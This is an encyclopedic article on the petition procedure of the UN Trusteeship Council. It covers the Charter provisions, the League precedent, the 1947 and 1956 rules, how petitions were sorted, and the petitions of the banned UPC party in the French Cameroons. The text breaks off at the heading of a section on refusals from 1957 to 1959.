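# The petition procedure of the UN Trusteeship Council

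## The trusteeship system and the right to petition

The petition procedure of the United Nations Trusteeship Council let the inhabitants of eleven territories complain to an international body about the states that governed them. It began in 1947, when the Council first met. A petition could be a letter, a telegram or a speech, and it could concern one person's grievance or the future of a whole territory. In a full examination, the governing state answered the petition, the Council considered both sides and adopted a resolution, and the petitioner received the result. The Council suspended its work in November 1994, after Palau, the last of the territories, became independent.

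### Trust territories and their governments

A trust territory was one that a state governed under UN supervision and by agreement with the UN. Chapter XII of the UN Charter set up the system. Article 77 allows for territories still under a mandate from the League of Nations (the UN's predecessor), territories taken from enemy states after the Second World War, and colonies that their rulers chose to place under the system. Ten of the eleven trust territories had been League mandates. The other was Somaliland, a former Italian colony in the second category, and no state chose to place a colony under the system.

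Each territory had a trusteeship agreement that set out the terms and designated the administering authority, the state that governed the territory and answered to the UN for it. Under Article 79, the "states directly concerned" agreed on the terms and a UN organ approved them. The article gave the inhabitants no part in this process, although the aims in Article 76 were largely about them. The administering authority was to promote their political, economic, social and educational advancement and their progress towards self-government or independence, taking account of their "freely expressed wishes". Article 76 also lists international peace, respect for human rights and equal commercial treatment for the nationals of all UN members.

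| Region | Trust territory | Administering authority | How trusteeship ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | Tanganyika | United Kingdom | Independent in 1961 |
| East Africa | Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | Independent in 1962 as Rwanda and Burundi |
| East Africa | Somaliland | Italy | Independent in 1960, as part of Somalia |
| West Africa | Togoland under British administration | United Kingdom | Joined the Gold Coast, independent as Ghana in 1957 |
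| West Africa | Togoland under French administration | France | Independent in 1960 as Togo |
| West Africa | Cameroons under British administration | United Kingdom | Divided between Nigeria and Cameroon in 1961 |
| West Africa | Cameroons under French administration | France | Independent in 1960 as Cameroon |
| Pacific | Nauru | Australia, jointly with New Zealand and the United Kingdom | Independent in 1968 |
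| Pacific | New Guinea | Australia | Independent in 1975, as part of Papua New Guinea |
| Pacific | Western Samoa | New Zealand | Independent in 1962 |
| Pacific | Pacific Islands | United States | Split into four, which left between 1986 and 1994 |

The League's mandates in the Middle East, such as Palestine and Syria, never became trust territories. The table includes all of the League's mandates in Africa and the Pacific except South West Africa (now Namibia), which South Africa refused to bring into the new system. The long legal dispute that followed produced much of the surviving commentary on what a right of petition meant.

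### The Council and the bodies above it

Only governments had seats on the Trusteeship Council, and the inhabitants of the trust territories had no vote. Article 86, in the United Nations' *Chapter XIII*, gave a seat to every UN member that administered a trust territory and to any permanent member of the Security Council that did not. While Britain, France and the United States all governed trust territories, the permanent members without one were China and the Soviet Union. The General Assembly then elected enough other states, for three-year terms, to make the numbers of administering and non-administering members equal.

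Each member has one vote, and a majority of those present and voting decides. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure for the Trusteeship Council* (1947), an abstention does not count as a vote, and a proposal that ties is put to a second vote and fails if it ties again. With full attendance, either the administering states or the states without territories could defeat any resolution by voting together, but neither group could pass one unless a member of the other joined it or abstained. A petitioner who wanted the Council to criticise a government therefore needed at least one administering state to support the resolution or abstain.

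Article 85 gives the UN's functions for ordinary trust territories to the General Assembly, in which every UN member sits, and has the Council assist it, "operating under the authority of the General Assembly". The Assembly dealt with these matters through its Fourth Committee, the committee on trusteeship and colonial questions, where every member also had a vote and the administering states were a small minority. According to *Article 87*, the UN's own study of how its organs applied that article, the Council did the direct work of supervision and reported on it to the Assembly, except that the Fourth Committee also heard petitioners. Petitioners could therefore address a second body with a different balance of votes. *Decolonizing One Petition at the Time* (Scartozzi, 2017) found that the Assembly on several occasions heard people from trust territories before the Council had taken up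 their case.

The American-run Pacific Islands were the only strategic area, a status that Article 82 allows a trusteeship agreement to give to all or part of a territory. For strategic areas, Article 83 moves the UN's functions from the General Assembly to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto as a permanent member. The Security Council was to use the Trusteeship Council's help on political, economic, social and educational matters, "without prejudice to security considerations". In practice the Trusteeship Council examined conditions and petitions in the islands much as it did elsewhere, but it sent its report to the Security Council.

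### Petitions under the League of Nations

The drafters of the UN Charter had a precedent in the League of Nations' mandates system. After the First World War, the League entrusted former German and Ottoman territories to states known as mandatories. The League's *The Mandates System* (1945) compares these states to guardians in civil law, who must act in the interest of their wards and take no profit from them. The comparison carried an assumption about the inhabitants of the territories, whom Article 22 of the League's Covenant describes as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves". Each mandatory reported every year to the League's Council. The Permanent Mandates Commission, a body of individual experts, examined the reports and advised the Council.

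Article 22 does not mention petitions. The League's Council introduced them by a resolution of 31 January 1923, as *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956) notes. That advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice later allowed oral hearings for the territory. An inhabitant of a mandated territory had to send a petition through the mandatory, the government it was likely to be about, which could add comments before forwarding it to Geneva. Anybody else could write directly to the chairman of the Mandates Commission, who set aside petitions he thought trivial and sent the rest to the mandatory for its observations.

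The League's publication defends this arrangement by citing the "peculiarly delicate position" of the mandatories, whose authority the League did not want to lessen. The United States quoted this passage to the International Court of Justice in *Admissibilité de l'audition de pétitionnaires par le Comité du Sud-Ouest africain*. According to the same passage, the Commission would not consider petitions that were anonymous, conflicted with the Covenant or the mandate, repeated a recent petition without important new information, or raised a dispute within the courts' jurisdiction.

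The Commission also would not hear petitioners in person. The question first arose in 1923, after the Bondelzwarts, a people of South West Africa, had rebelled against the South African administration. The Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society in London asked the Commission to hear someone who could put "the native case". According to the UN Secretary-General's dossier in the International Court of Justice's *Admissibility of Hearings of Petitioners by the Committee on South West Africa*, the Commission replied by telegram that it would welcome detailed information in writing. Individual members could talk privately to anyone who visited them, but the Commission made no official use of what they heard unless the visitor also put it in writing.

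In 1926 the Commission told the League's Council that it sometimes could not judge from the papers whether a petition was well founded, and that in such cases a hearing might prove indispensable. The Council consulted the mandatories, and all of them objected. According to the summary of their replies in the League's publication, they argued that a hearing with both sides present would turn the Commission into a court, weaken the mandatory's authority and give an opening to people more interested in disorder than in reform. In March 1927 the Council left the practice unchanged, and it never authorised a hearing afterwards. Sir Hersch Lauterpacht, one of the judges in the 1956 case, pointed out that a different outcome had been unlikely because the Council acted by unanimity and the principal mandatories sat on it.

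### What Article 87 granted and withheld

Against that background, Article 87 of the Charter is a large but guarded advance. It allows "the General Assembly and, under its authority, the Trusteeship Council" to consider the administering authority's reports, "accept petitions and examine them in consultation with the administering authority", arrange periodic visits to the territories, and take these and other actions in conformity with the trusteeship agreements.

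The UN Charter gave petitions a firmer legal basis than they had under the League, where they rested on a resolution that the League's Council could have withdrawn. Because petitions were now provided for in the UN's founding treaty, no administering authority could argue that complaints from its territory were outside the UN's concern. The Charter's clause on petitions also does not require inhabitants to petition through their government, bar outsiders from petitioning or require petitions to be in writing. The Trusteeship Council used that freedom to accept petitions directly and to hear oral ones.

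Under Article 87 of the Charter, the General Assembly and the Trusteeship Council "may" accept and examine petitions, but neither is obliged to take up any particular one. Under Article 88, by contrast, the administering authority of an ordinary trust territory "shall" report to the Assembly every year. The same "may" covers every power listed in Article 87, including the consideration of reports, so it seems to be the usual way of conferring powers rather than a sign of particular caution about petitions. Examining petitions became routine because the Council's rules of procedure put the petitions received on the provisional agenda of every session. The Council adopts its own rules under Article 90 and could change them by an ordinary majority.

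Lawyers disagreed about whether the inhabitants had a right to petition or could only hope that somebody would use a power in their favour. When the World Court first considered South West Africa, in 1950, it treated the League's 1923 rules as having given the inhabitants a right, which survived the League because Article 80 of the Charter preserved the existing rights of peoples. Judge Kojevnikov, the Soviet member of the Court in 1956, went further and counted even oral petitions among the population's "indefeasible rights", derived from the Covenant and still more from the Charter. The text of Article 87 better fits a narrower view, because it mentions no right or right-holder, and the Council would not have broken any of its terms by ignoring a petition. The safest description is that the inhabitants had a right to send a petition, which the UN's practice made real, but no Charter right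 to any particular treatment of it.

The power to "examine" petitions is also limited. The organs could look into a complaint and recommend a change, but the clause does not empower them to order one or to compensate the petitioner.

The phrase "in consultation with the administering authority" guarantees a voice to the government complained of and gives the petitioner no equivalent. But it requires the organs only to consult that government about petitions, not to obtain its consent. The next item in the same article does require agreement, since visits to the territories are to take place "at times agreed upon with the administering authority".

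It remained unclear how much consultation was enough, and Council members disagreed about it at their first session in 1947. According to the United Nations record of one early meeting, a speaker proposed that committees of three study petitions, with the government concerned holding one of the seats. According to the United Nations record of another, a speaker worried that members would read a complaint long before the reply, and wondered whether the Secretary-General should hold each petition until the administering authority had commented. That would have come close to the League's system. The Council instead had petitions circulated promptly, as the United Nations study explains, and fulfilled the duty to consult by asking the administering authority for a written reply.

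### The colonies left out

The trusteeship system covered eleven territories. Most people under colonial rule in 1947 lived elsewhere, in what the Charter terms non-self-governing territories, and Chapter XI of the Charter gave them far fewer protections. Article 73 uses the same phrase, "sacred trust", and declares the interests of the inhabitants paramount. For supervision, however, it requires the governing states only to send the Secretary-General statistical and other technical information on economic, social and educational conditions, and it lets them withhold information where security or constitutional considerations require. It does not mention petitions, and Scartozzi observes that Article 87 is the Charter's only provision on them.

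A farmer in Togoland under British administration could petition the UN against Britain under the Charter, but a farmer across the boundary in the British colony of the Gold Coast could not. The Fourth Committee extended petitioning beyond the trust territories in 1961, when Portugal was refusing to supply information about its colonies. The committee voted 78 to 5, with one abstention, to hear petitioners from the Portuguese territories. France, Portugal and the United Kingdom objected that the Charter provided for petitions only from trust territories. The Charter's text gave their objection some support, but the practice still spread to other colonies. By then most of the African trust territories had left the system.

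### The route of a petition

The procedure changed several times. The outline below covers the years of the Standing Committee on Petitions, 1952 to 1962, and draws mainly on the United Nations study.

1. The petitioner, who could be anyone and could remain anonymous, wrote to the UN or handed a petition to a visiting mission, the small group that the Council sent to each territory, usually every three years. A petitioner could also ask the Council for an oral hearing.
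2. The Secretary-General circulated the petition to the Council's members. If it was long he sent a summary first, and he could leave out a petition that was "manifestly inconsequential".
3. The Standing Committee, with three members from administering states and three from the others, sorted the petitions. A specific request or complaint went through the established procedure, the full treatment set out in steps 4 to 6. A general-problems petition, on a matter the Council had already taken up, normally waited for the debate on the territory's annual report and received no separate decision. The Council normally refused petitions about disputes that the territory's courts could settle.
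4. The administering authority sent its observations, the written reply to the petition. It also sent a special representative, an official who answered members' questions about the territory.
5. The Standing Committee examined the petition together with the observations and drafted a resolution.
6. The Council voted on the draft, and the Secretary-General informed the petitioner and the administering authority of the outcome. Often the resolution did no more than draw the petitioner's attention to the administering authority's observations.

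## How written petitions were submitted, sorted and excluded

On 31 March 1947, the first afternoon it discussed the question, the Trusteeship Council agreed on who could petition it. The Council found it harder to decide whether anyone should screen the petitions before it considered them, and it postponed that question twice. The rules it approved on 23 April provided for almost no screening. By 1956 they included several stages of it, and in the late 1950s most petitions went into a class that normally received no separate decision.

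### The debate of March and April 1947

Nine governments attended the first debate, which the United Nations' *Fifth Meeting* (1947) records in full. Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand and the United Kingdom administered trust territories. The other four were China, Iraq, Mexico and the United States, which did not yet administer the Pacific Islands. The Soviet Union did not attend.

Francis B. Sayre, the American president of the Council, told members they were on "uncharted ground" and asked whether they should consider petitions from outside the trust territories as well as from inside. Nobody objected in principle. Belgium's representative, Ryckmans, accepted outside petitions but wanted rules for rejecting "inopportune" ones. Members had recently argued over which UN bodies could put questions on the Council's provisional agenda. Ryckmans reasoned that if even the Security Council's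 right to do so was in doubt, a private person anywhere in the world could hardly gain that right by calling a question a petition.

Other members worried more about volume. Australia's representative, Makin, thought the Council should expect some "valueless" petitions, and feared that they would get in the way of serious ones. He suggested that the Council strike them from its agenda. Sir Carl Berendsen of New Zealand wanted the right of petition to be as liberal as possible, but did not want the Council swamped by what he called "the lunatic fringe", whose letters every government knew from home. France proposed a committee of perhaps two or four members to separate petitions that came through a territory's administration from those that came another way, and to advise the Council which petitions to refuse.

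The French plan could have let the route by which a petition arrived count for or against it, restoring some of the control that governments had under the League. Sayre postponed the question of screening that afternoon and, as the United Nations' *Sixth Meeting* (1947) shows, again the next day. According to the United Nations record of the eighth meeting, members had discussed screening the day before but did not write it into the rules.

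Under rule 85 of the United Nations rules of 1947, the Secretary-General had to circulate all written petitions promptly to the Council's members. The only exception was for strategic areas, where the Security Council held the UN's powers. The United States had asked for this exception on 1 April because a petition might come from a closed part of such an area. Rule 90 let the Council appoint a committee to make a preliminary examination of petitions at each session, but barred the committee from assessing their substance.

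### Who could write, and what counted as a petition

Rule 77 allowed petitions from "inhabitants of Trust Territories or other parties", which could include exiles, missionary societies and foreign trade unions. A petition had to concern the affairs of a trust territory or the operation of the trusteeship system. Petitioners did not need to have suffered any injury themselves or to have complained to local officials first.

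Almost any piece of writing could serve as a petition. Rule 79 allows a letter, a telegram, a memorandum or "other document", and the chapter on petitions sets no language, length or standard of evidence. The Secretariat's draft, the United Nations' *Provisional Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council*, had a narrower definition, which covered any document "received from a petitioner". Berendsen pointed out that this was circular, since nobody could recognise a petitioner without first knowing that the document was a petition. The final rule avoids this by defining a petition by its subject.

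The low threshold suited people with little schooling and no lawyer. It also meant that in 1947 a one-line telegram had the same formal standing as a long, documented grievance, and that a political movement could submit many petitions for the cost of paper and postage.

### Three channels

A petitioner could write directly to the Secretary-General, send the petition through the administering authority, or hand it to a visiting mission. Council members disagreed sharply about which of these channels to encourage.

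The case for going through the government was partly practical. Poynton, the British representative, expected many complaints to be small enough for a visitor to settle in a talk with the territory's director of education or medical services. If the mission took such a complaint to New York and the UN sent it back to the territory, he argued, four or five months would pass with nothing gained. He recalled that on his first day as secretary to a commission of inquiry into riots in Trinidad in 1937, an unemployed man complained that the oil companies would not let him go on strike. The man had walked about forty miles to apply for a job so that he could strike.

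Iraq's representative, Khalidy, answered that local officials would usually know of a dispute long before the UN did, so a petition was a sign that they had not resolved it. He added that a petition was a kind of accusation, and that nobody would hand an accusation against "Mr. X" to Mr. X. Berendsen replied the next day that this was a "very peculiar and particular" Mr. X, responsible for the peace and welfare of thousands of people, and that the Council should not encourage anyone to go behind his back. He proposed that every petition from inside a territory should go through the administering authority, but that the petitioner could send a copy to the Secretary-General at the same time.

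China and Mexico made the strongest case for the visiting missions. China's representative, Liu Chieh, thought they were the most useful channel because many inhabitants could not draft a formal petition or follow the procedure for sending one. Mexico's representative, Padilla Nervo, said that a matter could seem unimportant to an administering authority but be very important to the inhabitants. Sayre wanted missions to act as a "post office", without power to hear or decide petitions. Liu Chieh feared that this would waste their presence. He said that visitors could check the facts on the spot, especially where the administering authority meant well but its local officials carried out the policy badly.

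The Council kept all three channels open, so petitioners could submit through the administering authority, through a visiting mission or by writing to New York. Sayre had warned that burdensome conditions on the government channel would lead petitioners to avoid it, since they could write to New York or go to the newspapers instead. The 1947 rules accordingly required an administering authority that received a petition to forward it promptly, with or without comments. A mission could accept petitions and, after consulting the government's local representative, add its own observations.

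### The two-month deadline

A written petition could arrive at any time, but under rule 86 of the United Nations rules it normally went on the agenda of a regular session only if the administering authority had received it at least two months before the session. The Secretariat's notes to its draft rules had listed regular consideration of petitions as one advantage of holding sessions at fixed dates.

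France had asked for three months, to give the local administration time to comment. Liu Chieh objected that with only two sessions a year, this could easily delay a petitioner by half a year. Ryckmans, who had long experience of colonial administration, including in Ruanda-Urundi, thought any government would need at least two months. Padilla Nervo said members should not see the deadline as mainly for the government's benefit. He wanted people who wrote early enough to be certain that the Council would consider their petition at the next session. The final rule included the word "normally", so it did not quite guarantee this.

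The starting date mattered as much as the length. Poynton gave the example of people in Dar es Salaam, the capital of Tanganyika, who handed a petition to the local administration. If the period began only when the petition reached London, officials in the territory could "fool about" with it for two or three years first. The Council therefore started the period when either the local authority or the home government received a petition sent through the government. If a petition was sent directly to New York, the period began when the administering authority received it from the Secretary-General, so time in the post added to the petitioner's wait.

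Missing the deadline could delay a petition by months. In 1947 the Council planned to open its sessions in the second half of June and the second half of November, so a petition that the government received one day too late for November would normally wait until June, about nine months after its receipt. The wait could be shorter if the administering authority agreed to short notice, or if the Council decided, after consulting that authority, that the case was urgent and exceptional. By 1956 the Council had moved its sessions to January and June, which left the longest wait about the same.

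### What the local authorities saw

The territory's officials also received petitions that were handed to a visiting mission, because Rule 84 required that a copy of each go to "the competent local authority". France had asked for this on 31 March, when its representative, Garreau, said that he could hardly imagine a mission forwarding petitions to New York without immediately showing them to local officials. He added that this would save time, because the mission could collect the officials' comments before it left.

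Khalidy had argued the same afternoon that nobody should press unwilling local groups to send copies to the local authorities. In line with this, people who wrote to the Secretary-General did not have to send a copy to their own government. People who petitioned through a mission had no such choice, although they included many of those least able to write to New York. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council* (1956), the copy also started the two-month period on the day the local authority received it.

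One good reason for letting officials check petitions was that London and New York could not detect some forgeries without local help. Poynton described a petition he received as a junior official at the Colonial Office. It was beautifully typed, with a seal and twelve pages of signatures, but the colony's governor reported that only the first page of signatures was genuine. A government clerk had taken money to take the other eleven from an older petition on another subject, and some of the people named on them had been dead for up to two years.

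Ryckmans warned on both days that an administration which kept a petition while it prepared its comments might pressure the petitioner to withdraw it. Berendsen raised the possibility that a "recalcitrant administration" would try to suppress or delay a petition. These warnings carry some weight because both men represented administering states and had worked in colonial government. But neither described an actual case, so the debates are evidence that experienced officials thought such pressure plausible, not of how often it occurred.

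Ryckmans supported prompt forwarding partly because officials could not suppress a petition once it was in New York, but they could still find the petitioner. Writing directly to the Secretary-General only delayed this, because the administering authority received the petition for comment. Neither the 1947 nor the 1956 rules on petitions let petitioners ask the UN to withhold their names from the government.

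Petitioners who feared their own administration could best protect themselves by leaving the letter unsigned, which the Council allowed. But by 1956, anonymous letters no longer went automatically through the established procedure, even if they contained a specific complaint. This was understandable, since a government could not easily investigate what happened to an unnamed person, and the Secretary-General could not tell that person the result. Still, it meant that these petitioners had to choose between safety and a full examination of their complaint.

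### From circulating everything to sorting

The 1956 rules assigned each document to a class, which determined how much attention the document would receive. The table compares these rules with those of 1947.

| Kind of document | 1947 rules | 1956 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Specific request, complaint or grievance | Prompt circulation, as for every petition | Prompt circulation and the established procedure: rule 85(1) |
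| Petition on a general problem that the Council had already dealt with | No separate class | Circulation, but normally no established procedure: rule 85(2) |
| Anonymous letter | No separate class | Same treatment as a general-problems petition: rule 85(2) |
| "Manifestly inconsequential" petition | No separate class | No circulation, only an entry in a list with a summary: rule 85(4) |
| Other communication about the Council's work | Brought to the Council's attention unless inconsequential: rule 24 | Circulation unless inconsequential, but normally no established procedure: rule 24 |
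| Dispute for the courts | Normally inadmissible: rule 81 | Normally inadmissible: rule 81 |

Sorting could begin in the territory itself, where a visiting mission decided under rule 84(2) of the United Nations rules of 1956 which of the communications it received were petitions and which were for its own information. Only the petitions went to the Secretary-General to be handled under the petition procedure. The duty to give the local authority a copy also applied only to petitions, so a letter that the mission kept for information could remain private, but the Council had no obligation to consider it further.

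In New York, the Secretary-General first set aside the "manifestly inconsequential" petitions. Council members received only a list of these, with summaries. In 1947, rule 24 had used the same phrase only for communications other than petitions. When the Secretary-General circulated only a summary of a long petition, the Council, or its president between sessions, could ask for the full text.

He then separated specific petitions from general ones. Rule 85(1) covered petitions containing requests, complaints or grievances "seeking action by the Trusteeship Council". Rule 85(2) covered petitions about a general problem that had already been brought to the Council's attention and on which the Council had taken decisions or made recommendations. The first petition to raise a new general problem therefore did not fall under rule 85(2), but later ones did once the Council had acted, whether or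 not its action had solved the problem.

Rule 24 covered communications that were not petitions but related to the Council's activities. A letter of thanks or a statement of opinion that asked for nothing would be an example. Council members received these communications, but the administering authority did not have to answer them.

After this sorting, the Standing Committee on Petitions could still apply the established procedure to any general-problems petition, anonymous letter or rule 24 communication under rule 90(3), and the Council could do so if the committee declined. No similar provision covered petitions on the inconsequential list. Any UN member government that thought one of these important could propose the matter for the agenda under rule 9, but the rules gave the petitioner no way to request this.

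The 1947 rules applied the Council's voting procedure, including its rule on ties, to committees. If this procedure also applied to the Standing Committee, which was evenly divided, its three administering states could keep a petition in the lower class by voting together, and the petition's supporters would then have to win a majority in the Council.

By 1956 the Secretariat made the initial decision on which petitions were trivial and which repeated a known problem. Members had trusted it less in 1947. On 1 April that year they spent much of the meeting debating whether its staff could send out background notes with a petition. Khalidy called even a factual study "a very dangerous type of comment". Liu Chieh replied that he would need to know something about an obscure village before he could judge a petition from it. Most members wanted the staff to stay out of the substance of petitions.

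### Disputes for the courts

Under Rule 81, which stayed the same throughout, the Council normally did not admit petitions against judgments of the administering authority's competent courts or petitions about disputes that those courts could settle. The rule kept the Council from acting as a court of appeal, for which it had no judges and no means of hearing witnesses on both sides.

The rule against petitions challenging court judgments made an exception for challenges to legislation. A petitioner could argue that a law was incompatible with the UN Charter or the territory's trusteeship agreement, even if the courts had already decided cases under that law. If a court upheld a farmer's eviction under a land ordinance, for example, the farmer could not ask the Council to reverse the judgment, but could ask it to consider whether the trusteeship agreement permitted the ordinance. A successful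 petition might lead to a change in the law without returning the farmer's land.

Rule 81 normally excluded petitions about disputes that the courts were competent to deal with. This was reasonable for an ordinary quarrel between neighbours, since a local judge could hear both of them and a council in New York could not. It was harder to defend when the complaint was about the administration itself, because the courts belonged to the administering authority. The rule did not require the courts to be independent of the government, or the petitioner to be able to afford them, so the exclusion was more severe where these conditions were not met. The word "normally" allowed the Council to make exceptions, but gave petitioners no grounds for claiming one.

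### What the sorting did to the numbers

The French Cameroons strained the system more than anyone had expected in 1947. According to United Nations figures, about 35,000 communications came from the territory in 1956. Of these, 629 were specific complaints. The established procedure was applied to only 506 communications, or about 1 in 69.

In 1957 the Council created another body, the Committee on Classification of Communications, to deal with the volume of communications. By the middle of 1959 the committee had sorted 13,639 of them and placed 11,784, or 86 per cent, in the general-problems class.

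The new committee also went back over 1,131 older petitions, with these results:

| Classification | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the established procedure | 173 | 15.3% |
| General-problems petition | 333 | 29.4% |
| Other communication | 78 | 6.9% |
| Inadmissible | 547 | 48.4% |
| Total | 1,131 | 100% |

The review thus left 958 of the older petitions, about five in every six, without a full examination. General-problems petitions could still influence a debate on the territory, but inadmissible ones were not before the Council at all. Even the 173 petitions given a full examination were not guaranteed a reply, because administering authorities sometimes refused to answer parties they had banned.

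These figures count letters, so they are a poor measure of how many people had a grievance. One person could send several letters, and hundreds of people could sign the same one. Specific complaints made up a small share because most people who wrote to the UN either raised large political questions that the Council had already discussed or wrote something that its rules did not class as a complaint. The small share does not mean that conditions in the French Cameroons were good.

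### Was the sorting justified?

Some sorting was unavoidable. If the Council had spent even one minute on each of the 35,000 communications from one territory in 1956, it would have needed about 583 hours, or some 146 meetings as long as its four-hour meeting of 31 March 1947. The two Togolands had produced another 200,000 communications in 1955. Without sorting, a person with an urgent complaint about an arrest or a lost pension would have waited behind thousands of letters about independence, which is close to what Makin had feared.

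The case for considering general demands in the debate on a territory's annual report is stronger when many petitions repeat the same demand. If a thousand people ask for the same constitutional change, a thousand identical resolutions help none of them. The debate was in some ways a better place for such a demand, because the Council could consider the policy as a whole and question the official responsible for it. Petitions on general problems formally remained part of that debate. Members received them, the Standing Committee was to recommend how the Council should consider them, and rule 101 included petitions among the sources for the Council's yearly report on each territory.

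The objections are mostly about how the classes were defined. The general-problems class covered the subjects that mattered to the most people, such as independence and unification, and it applied as soon as the Council had made any recommendation on them. New petitions on that subject then no longer required an individual reply, so a government that ignored the recommendation was less exposed to them than before. Under rule 85(2), repeated petitions each received less attention, even though repetition might be evidence that a problem was getting worse.

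Many grievances were also both specific and general. A man arrested at a political meeting might describe his arrest as part of a campaign against his party and end his letter with a demand for independence. Under the 1956 rules, the person sorting his letter had to choose between rule 85(1) and rule 85(2), with no instruction for a letter that fitted both. A petitioner who knew the rules would have left out the politics and given names, dates and places. Few people in a trust territory could have known to do this, and those with access to a party organiser or a lawyer had an advantage that the Council had not intended.

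The Council could have dealt with duplicates less drastically by grouping the petitions on one subject, asking the administering authority for a single written reply and adopting a single resolution. This would have taken little more work than one ordinary examination, and every petitioner in the group would have received an answer. Rule 90(3) already allowed something close to this. If enough of its members agreed, the Standing Committee could choose one representative petition and apply the established procedure to it.

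## How the administering authority replied, and when it refused

After the sorting, each specific complaint went to the government it was about, and the Council normally waited for that government's answer before examining it. Governments answered most of these petitions. But in the late 1950s, France and Britain refused to answer petitions from a banned party, the Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC), and the Council did not examine those petitions.

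### The written reply

On many complaints, the administering authority's observations were the only detailed evidence the Council had besides the petition. The 1947 rules asked governments to send their observations fourteen days before a session "wherever possible". A petition normally had to reach the government two months before the session, so the government had at least six weeks to look into it. But because of the words "wherever possible", a government could reply late, or not at all, without breaking the rule.

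By 1956 the wording was stricter. Rule 86(4) of the United Nations rules required the government to submit "complete and precise" observations within three months of receiving the petition. If the Standing Committee moved a general-problems petition up to the established procedure, the three months began when the government learned of that decision.

Under the new deadline, a session could open a month before the reply was due, because a petition could still go on the agenda two months after the government received it. The rules also set no procedure for when no reply came. They did not allow the Council to treat the complaint as admitted, or expressly permit it to proceed on the petition alone.

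It was hard to protect petitioners who asked for secrecy because a government had to see a complaint to answer it. At its fourth session, the Council approved a practice for handling such requests. According to the United Nations study, the Secretariat first warned the petitioner that the local authorities would inevitably learn of any petition sent to the Council, and asked whether to send it. If the petitioner still wanted to remain unnamed, a committee decided whether the Council should consider the petition. If so, the committee passed it on without the name.

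### The special representative

Council members could question a government's special representative about its reply. Rule 92 entitled the administering authority to have someone present who was "well informed on the territory involved". Special representatives were normally officials from the territory, but in 1959 two men who lived in Somaliland served in this role, representing the Italian administration rather than the petitioners. The Council's *Official Records* show that India's representative, Rasgotra, welcomed the use of inhabitants and hoped other governments would do the same.

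An administering government had the right to send a special representative but did not have to. In practice, the Standing Committee did not examine petitions without one unless the government agreed. Rule 90(4) required the committee to finish examining, whenever possible, the petitions that a government "has agreed to have examined" without a representative. A government could therefore postpone an examination by sending no representative and withholding its agreement.

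### Could the petitioner answer?

The rules gave petitioners no chance to reply to the administering authority's observations. Under rule 93, the Secretary-General told them what the Council had done and sent them the records of the public meetings, but only after the decision. Many petitioners must have first learned what the authority had said about them from a resolution drawing their attention to its observations.

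A petitioner could ask to speak in support of a written petition, but needed the Council's permission and had to keep to the original subject. He could also write again. If the second letter contained new facts, the Secretariat could circulate it as a petition, and the government would have to answer that too. If the letter supported the first petition without adding anything new, the Secretariat treated it as an "other communication", as the United Nations study explains, and the established procedure did not normally apply. A second letter from a petitioner who thought the government's account was wrong, but had no new facts to add, could easily be classified this way.

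### The UPC and its complaints

The UPC was a nationalist party founded in the French Cameroons in 1948. Under its secretary-general, Ruben Um Nyobé, it demanded independence and the reunification of the French and British Cameroons. It petitioned the UN about both aims and about the treatment of its members. Its letters belong to a much larger body of petitions from the trust territories. In *African Activists in Independence-Era United Nations Trust Territories*, Terretta (2013) interprets these petitions as human rights claims.

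Before the ban on the UPC, France answered the party's petitions in detail. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petitions concerning the Trust Territory of the Cameroons under French Administration* (1954), a draft report by the Standing Committee, covers four UPC petitions. One was about bans on Um Nyobé's public meetings. France's special representative, Becquey, replied that the administration had prohibited meetings in only five places, and that Um Nyobé himself said he had held forty-four. Another was a complaint about the treatment of two pamphlets. Becquey said they had arrived in packages labelled as copies of the Labour Code, under the name of a printer who did not exist. One pamphlet was by then in circulation, and the other was on hold until a judicial investigation ended. A third petition was about a chief the administration had removed from office. In all three cases the draft resolution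 accepts France's explanation and makes no recommendation on the specific complaint.

The fourth petition, from the party's branch in M'Balmayo, was more successful. A man named Abessolo had been imprisoned while his application to annul his conviction was still pending. France admitted that a judge had carried out the sentence too early because of an unclear letter, and said it had reprimanded the officials responsible. Without France's reply, the Council would probably not have learned of the mistake. The petition also pointed out that the judge who sentenced Abessolo was the chief administrator of the district and had brought the charge himself. The draft expresses regret for the early imprisonment and urges France to speed up the separation of judicial and administrative powers.

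The same branch complained about the death of Edmond Owono, a former clerk in the district office. In its version, Owono asked two European officials for unpaid wages, they beat him, and he wounded one of them with a knife in self-defence. Armed Europeans then went to his hut, where one of them, Debost, shot him dead. Becquey said Owono was mentally disturbed and had attacked the district chief, and Debost had struck him on the back of the neck with a stick to stop him. By his account, Debost later broke down the door of the hut to arrest Owono and fired when Owono charged with a knife, and Owono fell backwards and hit his head. According to the official autopsy, Owono died from a hard blow to the back of the neck.

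The draft resolution makes no recommendation because a court had decided that Debost was justified both times. The party had no chance to respond to Becquey's account before the committee considered it. The party might have asked whether the bullet hit Owono, which of the two blows killed him, and why Debost broke down the door instead of waiting for Owono to come out. These questions do not show that the court was wrong, but the committee was in a poor position to judge without hearing the party's reply.

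### The ban and the returned letters

France dissolved the UPC by a decree of 13 July 1955, after violent clashes in Cameroon that spring. According to the Franco-Cameroonian Commission, which investigated France's part in suppressing the independence movement, the conflict turned from political and judicial repression into war between 1955 and 1960. Ketzmerick-Calandrino and Heise (2025) argue in *Temporalities of independence and closure* that trusteeship left more room for political action in Togoland than in Cameroon, where restrictive policies curtailed the independence movement.

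The ban soon affected the petition procedure. The visiting mission of late 1955 declined to accept communications sent through the dissolved organisations, and these later reached New York in the mailbags of 1956. The Council was also still working through petitions that the organisations had submitted before France dissolved them, and France had commented on these petitions. Some members of the Standing Committee held that the committee still had to recommend what the Council should do about each petition, even though the Council could no longer communicate with organisations that had lost their legal standing.

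According to the United Nations study, the committee voted 4 to 2 in each of these cases, on Belgium's proposal, to drop its usual reference to the petitioner and simply note the government's observations. Some resolutions about the territory did little more than note such observations. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petitions concerning the Trust Territory of the Cameroons under French Administration* (1958) corrects one of them by supplying its missing operative paragraph, a single sentence taking note of France's observations.

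Rule 93 still obliged the Secretary-General to tell petitioners the outcome, but the post office returned many of his letters to the dissolved organisations as undeliverable. In 1956 he asked the Council for guidance. France suggested writing to the individuals who had signed the petitions, and India agreed. The Soviet Union added that the Secretary-General could consult the Council again if too many of those letters were also returned. The Council took no final decision, and the Secretary-General followed France's suggestion.

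### The refusals of 1957 to 1959

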